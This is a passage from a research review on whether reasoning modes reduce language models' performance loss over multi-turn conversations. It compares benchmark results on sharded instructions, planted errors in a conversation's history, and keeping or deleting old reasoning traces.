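Thinking is more likely to help at the last turn, when the model has all the pieces and could use its trace to list them and solve the problem from scratch. Laban and Hayashi tested something similar, though not with a reasoning model. In their RECAP condition, the simulated user ends the conversation by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong, restating every piece and asking it to try again. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when given the same list in a fresh conversation. The recap recovered a little over half of the loss, even with a complete, accurate list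 and an extra attempt.

A reasoning trace that only collected the facts would therefore probably not restore the whole score. Something in the earlier conversation still lowers it. When Li and colleagues replayed conversations with the model's old replies blanked out, scores rose on some tasks, which suggests that those replies are responsible. A reasoning model might do better than GPT-4o if it used its trace to question its old answers as well as list the facts, but Laban and Hayashi tried RECAP only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

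### Why this is not a long-context problem

Every task in the test needs fewer than 20,000 tokens in total, and all except Summary usually fit within 8,000. A reasoning trace therefore has few distant facts to restate closer to the answer.

Reliability falls as soon as any information is held back. On 31 instructions that could be divided into one to eight pieces, GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight. Most of that increase comes from the first split, but Laban and Hayashi understate the further rise for GPT-4o when they say that the number of pieces makes no major difference once there are at least two.

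Having several turns isn't harmful in itself, either. In a seventh task, the user gave the model a German document two sentences at a time to translate into English. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored at least as well as when they got the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences added to the translation without changing what was already there, whereas the last piece of the snowball problem changes the whole answer.

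### Newer models

In early 2026, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the accuracy loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Provenance Brief (2026), a news digest that carried the story under the same title, names GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 among the newer models. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10% to 20%. In the original test, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than 20% on Code.

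The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks. The original 39% loss compares SHARDED with FULL, while The Decoder describes the new test as comparing SHARDED with CONCAT. Against CONCAT, the original loss was roughly 36%, so the real change, from 36% to 33%, could be only about three points. Neither report gives the thinking settings. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 can both run with thinking off, so the 33% could describe models with thinking on, with it off, or a mixture.

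Li and colleagues (September 2026) report the average loss across the six tasks for each of five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o lost 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete instructions but not the smallest loss. Losses were large on Database, as in the original test, and also on Actions. They were smallest on Summary.

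Li and colleagues' settings make it hard to judge whether thinking explains the smaller losses of the two newest models. If reasoning tokens counted toward the 1,000-token cap on replies, the models had little room to think. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, which also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, found that the model's responses often exceeded 1,000 tokens and raised the limit to 10,000. Li and colleagues may therefore have tested GPT-5.6 Luna with less thinking than it normally does, or with some of its replies cut short.

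GPT-4o lost about 28 points on average in the original test but 19 in this one. Li and colleagues scored only the final answer, set the temperature to zero and drew their coding problems from one source instead of two. Scoring only the final answer should have made the loss larger, so the other differences must have more than offset that effect. The 9-point gap between the two studies for GPT-4o is as large as the range across all five models in the second study, so comparing a newer model's loss in one study with an older model's loss in another is unreliable.

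### Questions that need a document search

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* applies the sharded test to questions that require several facts, such as who wrote the novel behind the Stanley Kubrick film sampled on a particular album. A search system fetches documents at every turn, and the model answers from them. The study covers 750 questions, ten models and 1.5 million conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna reasoned at every turn, and the researchers turned reasoning off in every other model that had it.

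The scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer. Each score is an average over seven search methods, with all the user's messages up to that point used as the search query.

| Model | Thinking | FULL | SHARDED | Absolute drop | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | On | 57.4 | 52.0 | 5.4 | 91% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Off | 52.4 | 49.3 | 3.1 | 94% |
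| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 49.4 | 44.0 | 5.4 | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 47.3 | 42.5 | 4.8 | 90% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Off | 44.3 | 43.6 | 0.7 | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 39.0 | 29.5 | 9.5 | 76% |

GPT-5.6 Luna had the best score in both conditions, but two models with thinking off kept a larger share of their scores. Luna's unreliability rose by about 5 points, the smallest increase among the ten models, although several others were close. When the models had to answer without any documents, Luna lost 18%, about the same as the 17% average.

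Losses in this study averaged 11.7% with documents, much less than in the original test. Unreliability rose by 47% instead of 112%. One likely reason is that each turn triggers a new search, which can find evidence that an earlier one missed. The instructions also told the models that they could ask the user to clarify, and about 41% of their replies in conversation were clarifying questions. The hint that Laban and Hayashi gave GPT-4o did little, so permission to ask probably isn't the whole explanation. A draft answer of a few words may also interfere less with later answers than a draft program does.

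Even in pairs of conversations where the search had found every supporting document in both FULL and SHARDED, the models scored 11.6 points lower in SHARDED. The loss ranged from 4.0 points for Gemma-4-31B to 19.0 for Qwen3-14B, both with thinking off. Models can evidently differ greatly without any difference in thinking, which is another reason not to infer much from a single reasoning model.

### A model labeled as thinking

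Wizwand's *Multi-turn conversation performance on Average*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists February 2026 scores for a version of DeepSeek V3.2 labeled "Thinking". Its score fell from 94.7 when instructions came all at once (FULL) to 60.8 when they came in pieces (SHARDED), while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 86.9 to 53.6. The thinking model still scored about 7 points higher in SHARDED, but the two lost nearly identical amounts, 33.9 and 33.3 points. The thinking model kept a slightly larger share of its FULL score (64% against 62%), but its errors grew 7.4-fold, against 3.5-fold for GPT-4o-mini.

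The figures seem to come from *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), which uses only the four pass/fail tasks and reveals the pieces in a fixed order. The paper argues that a random order could confuse a model because one piece might change a quantity before another defines it. It describes the original order as random, but Laban and Hayashi say the simulated user picked whichever piece best suited the conversation. GPT-4o-mini averaged 50.4 on the same four tasks in the original test, so if the figures do come from the fixed-order version, the order of the pieces explains little of the loss.

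These scores still compare two unrelated models. The 21.1-point loss that Li and colleagues measured for DeepSeek V3.2 can't serve as the missing comparison, because it covers six tasks and uses different scoring. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested two small reasoning models on 103 sharded math problems, but it varied how much of the conversation the models kept. DeepSeek V3.2 can run with thinking on or off. Repeating the four tasks with thinking off would show how much the reasoning trace contributes to its score of 60.8 in conversation, and whether the 33.9-point loss would be larger without the trace.

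## Does switching thinking on help in other kinds of conversation?

Both studies that tested the same model with thinking on and off in dialogue found higher scores with it on. The gains were large when the model had to find and combine things the user had said earlier, but close to zero when it had to refrain from something the user was asking for. Neither study compared the two modes on the same tasks outside a conversation, so the results don't show whether thinking reduces multi-turn degradation.

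### Six demands of a long conversation

The broader study is by Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MultiTurn*, a Chinese benchmark of 209 conversations with 12 to 76 turns. The team reviewed failures of a real chatbot, picked out six recurring kinds and wrote new conversations to test each one:

- Constraint memory: in turn 2 the user complains about cat hair on the couch. In turn 45, after much talk about skincare and television, they ask for ten flowers for the home and suggest lilies, which are toxic to cats.
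- Precise execution: a food blogger sets dozens of rules for a recipe, then makes a late change that affects several of them.
- Constraint synthesis: a monthly price goes from 99 to 79 to 129 and back to 99, and the model must write the final price list.
- Object localization: the user describes ten potted plants, then asks for care notes on those that meet a complicated set of conditions.
- Action suppression: the user lists the formal conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine. None has been met, but the user asks for a quarantine plan anyway.
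- Reference resolution: the user asks "Does it still go that way?" about a rule from a dozen turns earlier, just after discussing something similar.

Each task has between 3 and 176 yes-or-no scoring items with different weights. The main score, called importance, is the weight of the items a response satisfies divided by the total weight. Strict accuracy counts only responses that satisfy every item. For constraint memory, action suppression and reference resolution, failing the central item sets both scores to zero, so a flower list that includes lilies scores zero even if its watering advice is good. A program checks precise execution, and three language models judge the rest.

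Five model families ran with thinking on and off. The table shows how many points thinking added to the importance score, averaged over three runs.

| Dimension | Hy3 | Hy3 preview | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | 19.0 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 21.0 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Precise execution | 15.8 | 13.6 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 22.0 | 13.1 |
| Constraint synthesis | 0.6 | 7.0 | −9.4 | 7.3 | 10.3 | 3.2 |
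| Object localization | 20.1 | 19.5 | 17.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 20.5 |
| Action suppression | 0.5 | −1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Reference resolution | 4.7 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| Overall | 10.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 10.4 |

Strict accuracy rose much less, by 1.7 to 6.5 points. Even with thinking on, the best of these five families, Kimi K2.6, got everything right in only 25.9% of its responses.

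In most of the dimensions, each model wrote its own earlier replies, so thinking could have improved the whole conversation rather than only the last answer. To separate these effects, the team ran a side experiment that gave every model the same history, containing GPT-5.5's replies, and tested four of the five families with thinking on and off. Thinking still added 8.5 to 21.4 points on constraint memory. This was a single run with one judge, but it suggests that thinking at the last turn can help a model recover a casual remark from forty turns earlier.

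The same experiment helps explain why Kimi K2.5 did worse on synthesis with thinking. When the model wrote its own replies, it scored 43.0 with thinking and 54.7 without. With all earlier replies removed, it scored 74.7 with thinking and 76.0 without. Most of the gap therefore seems to have come from what the thinking version had written earlier in the conversation, such as summaries containing old prices.

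### Why restraint barely improved

In the quarantine task, a correct reply records what has happened and which conditions are still unmet, without producing the plan. Some models wrote that there would be no quarantine for now but then filled in the quarantine steps as notes.

Forgetting can't explain this failure, because the user repeats the conditions several times and mentions in the final request that the head of quality assurance hasn't signed and the laboratory system has no failed result. Changing who wrote the earlier replies also made little difference. Across 17 models, the average score on action suppression stayed between 55.8 and 57.3, while the average on synthesis rose by 14 points when the models no longer had to rely on their own earlier replies. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to an "action prior", a learned tendency to produce what the user asks for.

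That explanation comes from ruling out alternatives, but other results fit it. General ability hardly helped either. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came last of the 22 configurations overall but scored 56.2 on action suppression, above Qwen 3.6 Plus with thinking on. When all models were given the same history, all four families scored slightly lower on action suppression with thinking on.

Task selection may have hidden some benefit from thinking. The team kept 35 of 341 candidates for action suppression and rejected those that were too easy for models, so the set may lack cases where thinking easily gets a model to hold back. However, the filter for reference resolution was stricter (35 of 700 kept), and thinking still added 7.3 points there.

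### Three agents and a bomb

Thinking sharply reduced wrong actions in a cooperative game, but only when it had no token limit. In *Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026), three copies of a model try to defuse a simulated bomb. One agent can see the bomb but can't hear. Another has the manual but can communicate only with 42 hand symbols that have no agreed meaning. The third can cut the wires but can't see. The team must invent a code so that the agent with the manual can signal the right wire to the agent that can see, which then tells the third agent which wire to cut.

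An agent loses the game if it takes one wrong action or runs out of rounds. The limit is between 8 and 24 rounds and is hidden from the agents. The researchers ran Qwen-3.8-Flash with three thinking settings on 24 types of puzzle, with three puzzles of each type and three runs per puzzle, for 216 episodes per setting.

| Thinking | Success | Wrong action | Out of rounds | Never tried an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
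| Off | 20.4% | 97 | 75 | 71 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 30.6% | 109 | 41 | 36 |
| No cap | 59.7% | 27 | 60 | 51 |

(The last column is part of the "out of rounds" column.)

Wrong actions rose from 97 to 109 under the cap, but the number of teams that acted also rose, from 145 to 180. Among those teams, the share that lost through a wrong action fell from 67% to 61%. Limited thinking mostly got more teams to act and made them only a little more accurate. With uncapped thinking, the share fell to 16%.

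These gains are more impressive than they look because, even with thinking off, every agent was instructed to write out its private reasoning in ordinary prose before making a move. In LongBench Pro, by contrast, models with thinking off had to answer immediately.

Longer thinking most likely reduced wrong actions by helping the agents agree on a code and find the right wire, rather than by making them more restrained. Li and colleagues used language models to classify 771 losses from the main test of seven models. About 60% came from failed communication, about 25% from working out the wrong wire or the wrong moment, and only 26 losses from acting before the team had any answer. Li and colleagues don't give this breakdown for Qwen with thinking on.

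Caution alone wouldn't have been enough. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Luna increasingly detailed advice on how to communicate, its wrong actions fell from 62 to 37, but the number of teams that ran out of rounds doubled and the success rate fell from 40.7% to 20.8%.

### Asking for missing facts

When a task allows questions, models that think ask for missing facts, but they often stop too soon. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses problems with a known number of missing facts. For example, an animal that can swim might be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. To be sure which it is, a model has to find out whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. The model can ask for one fact per turn and must decide when to answer.

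The researchers record whether a model collected enough facts to determine the answer, separately from whether its answer is right. This matters because a model can often guess correctly without enough facts. On an older set of medical questions, a thinking version of Qwen3-30B chose the right option 58% to 69% of the time from the incomplete description alone, compared with 86% to 91% when it had all the facts.

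Most of the models in the study are reasoning models, including GPT-5. On logic puzzles, the models judged that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of cases, but when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked exactly the right facts in more than 40% of puzzles with two missing, or 20% with three, and telling the models how many to look for helped only a little. They could solve the puzzles once they had the missing values, so their difficulty was in working out which facts to ask for.

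The 0.6% figure probably makes the models look better than they are, because the researchers had asked them how many facts were missing. A user who reveals the snowball problem piece by piece doesn't ask that question.

When relevant facts made up a larger share of the facts a model considered in its first reasoning trace, the model was more likely to end up with enough information. This held even after the researchers adjusted for trace length and puzzle difficulty. It made almost no difference whether the trace acknowledged in general terms that more information was needed. So noticing a gap doesn't seem to help much unless the model also works out what would fill it. Huang and colleagues didn't compare thinking with non-thinking modes, so we can't tell from their study whether thinking made the models ask better questions.

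### Changes from one question to the next

Comparisons between different models don't consistently show that reasoning models decline less over a conversation. In *ThReadMed-QA*, GPT-5 started with a higher score than GPT-4o but lost about twice as many points by the patient's third question.

Much of that decline may come from the questions. When the team replaced the models' earlier answers with those of the physicians who had replied to the real patients, scores on the third question fell further, from 59.0 to 50.0 for GPT-5 and from 50.2 to 45.4 for GPT-4o. If the models' own bad answers had been the main problem, scores should have risen. The researchers conclude that follow-up questions are harder in themselves. But the swap also removed material that GPT-5 could have built on, since physicians averaged 62 words per answer and GPT-5 averaged 386.

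*ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models as assistants that look things up through online services. Each of the 2,620 conversations starts with a vague request, such as asking when the "big game" is, and continues with two follow-ups. The table shows the percentage of requests that each of six of these models completed.

| Model | Thinking | First request | Third request | Absolute drop | Retention |
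|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 65.2 | 50.3 | 14.9 | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | On | 65.2 | 49.0 | 16.2 | 75% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | None | 67.7 | 62.0 | 5.7 | 92% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | On | 65.8 | 60.1 | 5.7 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not stated | 74.7 | 68.6 | 6.1 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not stated | 57.6 | 55.5 | 2.1 | 96% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B started at about the same level and declined by similar amounts, although only GPT-OSS-120B was reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B are a similar pair, but they declined much less. Part of GPT-OSS-120B's drop is unrelated to memory or reasoning, since in 56.1% of its conversations it wrote an answer without using the command that closes a request. The scoring may also exaggerate the declines, because the judge sees only the search results for the current request and can reject an answer that correctly reuses an earlier result.

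GPT-5.4-mini declined least by both measures in the table, but Gholami and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that it handles conversation better, because it also had the lowest score on the first request. It looked up less information than any other model, and it gave up on the request in 6.9% of its final answers. Behaviors like these cause failures from the first request, so the score has less room to fall later. Claude Opus 4.8 lost more points, but its completion rate on third requests was still 13 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4-mini's.

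### Memory and restraint

On present evidence, switching thinking on helps models remember what was said far more than it helps them avoid answering too early. *Hy-MultiTurn* measures both in the same models and reports average gains of 18.1 points for constraint memory and 0.9 for action suppression.

The bomb game doesn't contradict this. Its agents failed mostly because they hadn't worked out the right answer or hadn't passed it on, and a longer trace can help with that. In the quarantine task, the model already has every fact it needs, and the difficulty is that the user wants the plan now. The premature answers in sharded tests probably involve both problems. The model may not notice that a fact is missing, which thinking could help with, but a user is also waiting for an answer, and thinking seems to make little difference to how the model handles that pressure.

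## Does thinking protect a model from its own earlier mistakes?

Thinking protects models from their own earlier mistakes in at least one simple task, keeping a running total over many turns. With thinking off, models make more errors when the conversation already contains wrong answers. Qwen3 models with thinking on are hardly affected, probably because they work out each answer from scratch. The protection is much less reliable in ordinary conversations, because an earlier reply can change how the model interprets the task.

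### A running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In the simplest version, the user sends one word per turn, and the model replies with the total of the values so far. In the sample prompt, "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64. If the user sends them in that order, the correct replies are 88, 57 and −7.

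The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But with thinking off, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

Some of this is the same accumulation of small errors as in the record-counting task. But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. Either the growing length or the mistakes already in the conversation could be responsible.

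### Planting mistakes in the history

The researchers rewrote the model's earlier replies to separate the two causes. In this example, the second reply is wrong in one version of the history.

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct history | History with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 61 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | Model should answer −7 | −3 counts as correct |

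An answer counts as correct if it adds the right value to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. A planted error therefore doesn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

The team then made different shares of the earlier replies wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories were all about equally long. If accuracy at turn 100 is below its starting level after a fully correct history, length is the likely cause. Any further drop as the share of errors rises must come from the errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

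Both effects appeared. Smaller models lost accuracy even when the history was correct. Three non-thinking models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Greater size had largely solved the length problem, at least for 100 short turns, but had not solved self-conditioning.

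With thinking on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all of their earlier answers were wrong as when none were. The errors no longer made a clear difference, which is better evidence of protection than a higher average score would be.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These percentages are only a rough indication, since an agent can also repeat a mistake because the problem is too hard for it.

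### Reinforcement learning or deleted traces?

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why thinking helped. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to give correct answers instead of plausible continuations of the text, which after a list of wrong totals would be another wrong total. Or earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the software deleted their old reasoning traces after each turn.

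Neither reinforcement learning nor deleting old traces is enough alone to explain the protection. Qwen3 models use the same weights with thinking on or off, but they self-condition when it is off, so past reinforcement learning doesn't protect them unless they also think. Deleting traces can't explain the difference between the modes either. A non-thinking model has no traces to delete, so the history in both modes contains only the user's words and the bare totals. The modes differ because the thinking model writes a new trace before it answers.

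One control does support the idea that giving a model less of its history helps. Gemma 3 12B, which has no thinking mode, was given only its most recent turns, and it performed better as this window was shortened. But a shorter window also means a shorter context, so part of the gain may have come from reducing long-context degradation. The method also suits this task unusually well, because the model needs only the latest total from the earlier conversation.

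Gemma 3 models prompted to reason step by step still self-conditioned when the history included their old reasoning traces. When the researchers removed those traces, the models stopped reasoning and copied the bare-answer format of the history. Reinforcement learning probably matters here because it taught Qwen3 to write a new trace even when the conversation contains no earlier ones. The new trace lets the model calculate the total instead of continuing a pattern. Sinha and colleagues didn't test thinking models with their old traces left in, so it is unclear how much deleting them helps.

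They also report that the thinking models' traces did not refer back to earlier answers. If so, the models must have added up all the words again, which in the example gives −7 even if the second reply was wrong. But under the stated scoring rule, −7 would count as wrong after the planted error. So either the researchers also accepted true totals, or the models relied on the latest total more than their traces suggested.

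Telling a model to check its earlier answers was not a good substitute for thinking. Gemma 3 did better at first, but the checks filled its context window sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled hardly improved, and they sometimes made arithmetic errors during the checks.

### New reasoning and old notes

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested separately what a model gains from writing new reasoning and from keeping old reasoning. The agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. It was occasionally told that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked. It could always work this out from the history, which stayed visible in every condition.

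The table shows how often Qwen3-8B broke the rule, as a share of its attempts to move or delete a file.

| Condition | 8 turns | 16 turns |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| New reasoning each turn, old reasoning deleted | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| New reasoning each turn, old reasoning kept | 1.4% | 1.7% |

Most of the benefit came from reasoning at the time of each action, which fits the running-sum result. Keeping reasoning from earlier turns made no clear difference over 8 turns but helped over 16.

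Old notes can also mislead an agent. In one experiment, the researchers waited until the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced that the file had become locked. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the file in 31 of 75 cases when its notes were in the prompt and in 10 of 75 when they weren't. With both notes and new reasoning, it still tried in 21 of 75.

A new reasoning trace protects the model only if the trace is right. Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B traces written for a nearly identical history in which a locked file was unlocked. The model then moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, although its prompt contained the correct information. It never moved the file when given traces it had written for the actual history.

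### Should old traces be kept?

Whether to keep old traces depends on the model and the task, and developers don't agree on a default. Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 delete them by default. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI recommends sending them back, Google warns that results may get worse without them, and DeepSeek advises discarding them. The paper also lists Anthropic as removing old traces, which is true only of Anthropic's older models.

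Within a single turn, a model that uses tools often thinks between tool calls, which developers call interleaved thinking. Until the turn ends, some providers reject requests that leave out this reasoning.

Li, Jia and colleagues measured the effect of deleting traces from earlier turns while keeping the model's actions and their results. They used tasks of two to eight turns from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which models operate simulated software. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

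| Model | Old traces kept | Old traces deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8 | 0.5 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2 | 2.7 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1 | 27.8 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 40.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9 | 4.9 |

Training is a more likely explanation for the pattern than model size, since the three models with 32 billion parameters include both the largest loss and a tiny gain. Qwen3's standard format deletes old traces, so the model has probably learned to work without them, while Baichuan-M2 may depend on them. In one example, Baichuan-M2 made a single tool call after its old traces were deleted and then stopped.

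A model's success rate can stay the same even when it does more work. Qwen3-8B finished one task both with and without its old traces, but it needed 6 tool calls with them and 410 without them.

*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found a small advantage for keeping traces on the same benchmark, about 3% to 5% for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. This is larger than the near-zero result for Qwen3-8B in the table, but both studies suggest that keeping traces makes little difference for Qwen3 on these tasks.

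Keeping or deleting old traces can matter a lot for the same model family on other tasks. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) ran agents from the same starting points with old traces either kept or deleted. On HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several articles, deleting the traces lowered four models' scores by between 9 and 23 percentage points. On ScienceWorld, a text game about simple experiments, it made no clear difference to how many tasks the Qwen3 models solved. gpt-oss-20b solved 20 of 88 ScienceWorld tasks with its old traces deleted and only 3 with them kept, although the custom format used for that model's history may have contributed to the difference.

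Deleting reasoning traces also doesn't reliably save money. A server can often reuse its earlier computation for unchanged text, but deleting a trace means it must reprocess the text that followed. The agents also wrote different text after their old reasoning was deleted. Under these conditions, Wisznia and colleagues estimate that deletion made three of the four Qwen3 models 1.7 to 1.9 times as expensive to run on ScienceWorld.

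Keeping earlier reasoning may do more harm in conversations without tools. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash on four tasks: social role-play, emotional support, persuading people to donate, and bargaining. Keeping earlier reasoning lowered the average result on the first three and raised it on bargaining.

The safest approach is to start with the developer's recommended format and test both settings on the intended task. Results for another model are a poor guide, even one of the same size or from the same developer.

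### Replies that stay in the conversation

Deleting a reasoning trace doesn't remove a mistake that has reached the visible reply. When Li and colleagues blanked out the replies as well in sharded conversations, scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average.

That average combines large gains and large losses. Blanking the replies raised scores by 22.3 points on Actions but lowered them by 13.3 on Code, where the model may have lost a draft that was mostly right. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points on average, while the other four models gained. On the pass/fail tasks, blanking turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

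To find which replies caused the harm, the team then selected 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it was given the complete instruction. They replaced one earlier reply at a time and had the model regenerate all the later ones. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result.

That figure overstates the harm from individual replies. Each conversation got about six attempts, and a conversation chosen because it went badly will sometimes go better on a second try. Li and colleagues checked for this on 40 Qwen3-14B conversations by comparing edited reruns with unedited ones. Editing still raised scores by 8.5 points on average, so some replies were harmful.

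Most replacements didn't help, though. Averaged over the 237 conversations, 31.5% improved the result, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% made it worse. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to the effect of replacing it, so a simple rule such as deleting the oldest replies wouldn't single out the harmful ones.

Agents that act over many turns may still benefit from having most of their history removed at once. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026), letting the history grow to 12 turns and then cutting it to the latest one gave an average score of 68.9 across eight environments, compared with 64.9 for always keeping the latest six turns.

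Li and colleagues didn't compare thinking with non-thinking modes, but other studies show that earlier replies also hurt reasoning models' performance. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replacing the earlier replies with a placeholder helped small reasoning models recover part of the performance they had lost on sharded math problems. In some failures, the model had invented a detail in an early turn and kept using it. In another, flawed reasoning from earlier turns led it to conclude that the problem was impossible.

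The same study tested GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort on real chat logs. Another model judged that 104 of GPT-5.2's 729 responses (14.3%) wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead, but the new code kept a setting from the UMAP version.

In 96 of these cases, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared every time. This shows that length alone didn't cause these errors, but the result is partly guaranteed, since unrelated text contains no old code or false claim for the model to carry over.

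### Thinking models and their own replies

Ye and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that thinking doesn't fully protect a model from its own earlier replies. On their *Hy-MultiTurn* benchmark, they compared conversations that included each model's own replies with versions that included only the user's messages. All five models in the table had thinking on. Synthesis tasks are like the example with the changing prices, and memory tasks are like the one with the cat.

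| Model | Synthesis, own replies | Synthesis, replies removed | Memory, own replies | Memory, replies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.3 | 84.1 | 59.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 57.4 | 70.5 | 48.7 | 34.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 54.4 | 72.7 | 30.3 | 24.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.5 | 73.4 | 35.0 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.4 | 67.3 | 13.8 | 18.8 |

On synthesis, three of the five models scored 13 to 23 points higher without their own earlier replies, while the two DeepSeek models were unaffected. Earlier replies can evidently mislead some models even when they think again before answering.

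Removing the models' earlier replies from the history lowered memory scores for three of the five models. A good reply can make a detail from the user's message easier to find later by repeating it. The average memory score across the models in the experiment was 44.3 with their own replies in the history, 41.2 with no replies, and 53.4 with GPT-5.5's replies. Deleting all of a model's replies would therefore remove useful reminders along with the mistakes.

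A compromise is to keep a one-sentence summary of each reply. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, these summaries worked about as well as full replies, or better, for three of the four models. That test used real chats, in which 36.4% of the later requests could be answered without any of the earlier conversation, so it is weaker evidence about tasks that build up over many turns.

### Why the running sum is easier to repair

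The protection in the running-sum task probably doesn't carry over to sharded instructions because the mistakes are of a different kind. A wrong total doesn't change the rule for the next turn, and the user's messages contain everything needed to recalculate it, so a model can safely ignore all its earlier answers.

In the snowball problem, an early reply can contain an interpretation of the whole task. If the model has assumed that snowballs don't melt and written out a solution, the later message about melting looks like a correction to that solution. The model may then adjust its old figure instead of starting again. To avoid this, its new reasoning has to separate what the user said from what the model assumed, which is harder than repeating an addition.

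Thinking also can't protect a model from a mistake that the thinking produces. Careful work is enough for the running sum because every turn has a correct answer. The first turn of the snowball problem doesn't have one yet, so if the model invented the missing figures, even a long and careful calculation would only add a wrong answer to the conversation.

The planted errors may also be unusually easy to ignore, because they are numbers with no supporting argument. Replies in real conversations contain explanations, code and plans that a new trace can build on. Mouseli and Moayedi's swapped traces show that a model can follow a plausible line of reasoning even when it contradicts the facts in the prompt.

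The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, because none of these studies planted mistakes in sharded conversations and compared thinking with non-thinking modes. A direct test could give the same model a snowball conversation with either a neutral early reply or a wrong solution, and run both versions with thinking on and off. If thinking protects the model, the wrong solution should hurt its performance less with thinking on.

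## Does a long reasoning trace harm the model that writes it?

Long reasoning traces often end in wrong answers, but there is little evidence that the length itself causes the errors. The best-established problem is that small models often run out of tokens before they finish reasoning. Models can also abandon a right answer or follow a mistake from earlier in the trace. When researchers deleted old reasoning from the context and let large models continue, the models mostly scored about the same, so the old text probably did little harm.

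At least four things can make long traces look harmful:

- Difficulty: harder problems lead to longer traces and also to more mistakes.
- Running out: the trace reaches a token limit, or would never end, so there is no answer to score.
- Second-guessing: the model finds the right answer, keeps going and replaces it.
- Earlier text: something in the trace misleads the model, or the amount of text makes the useful parts harder to find.

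A long trace harms the model as added context only if the text already written makes the model's later output worse. Comparing the accuracy of long and short traces can't separate this effect from other causes.

### Accuracy can peak at a middle length

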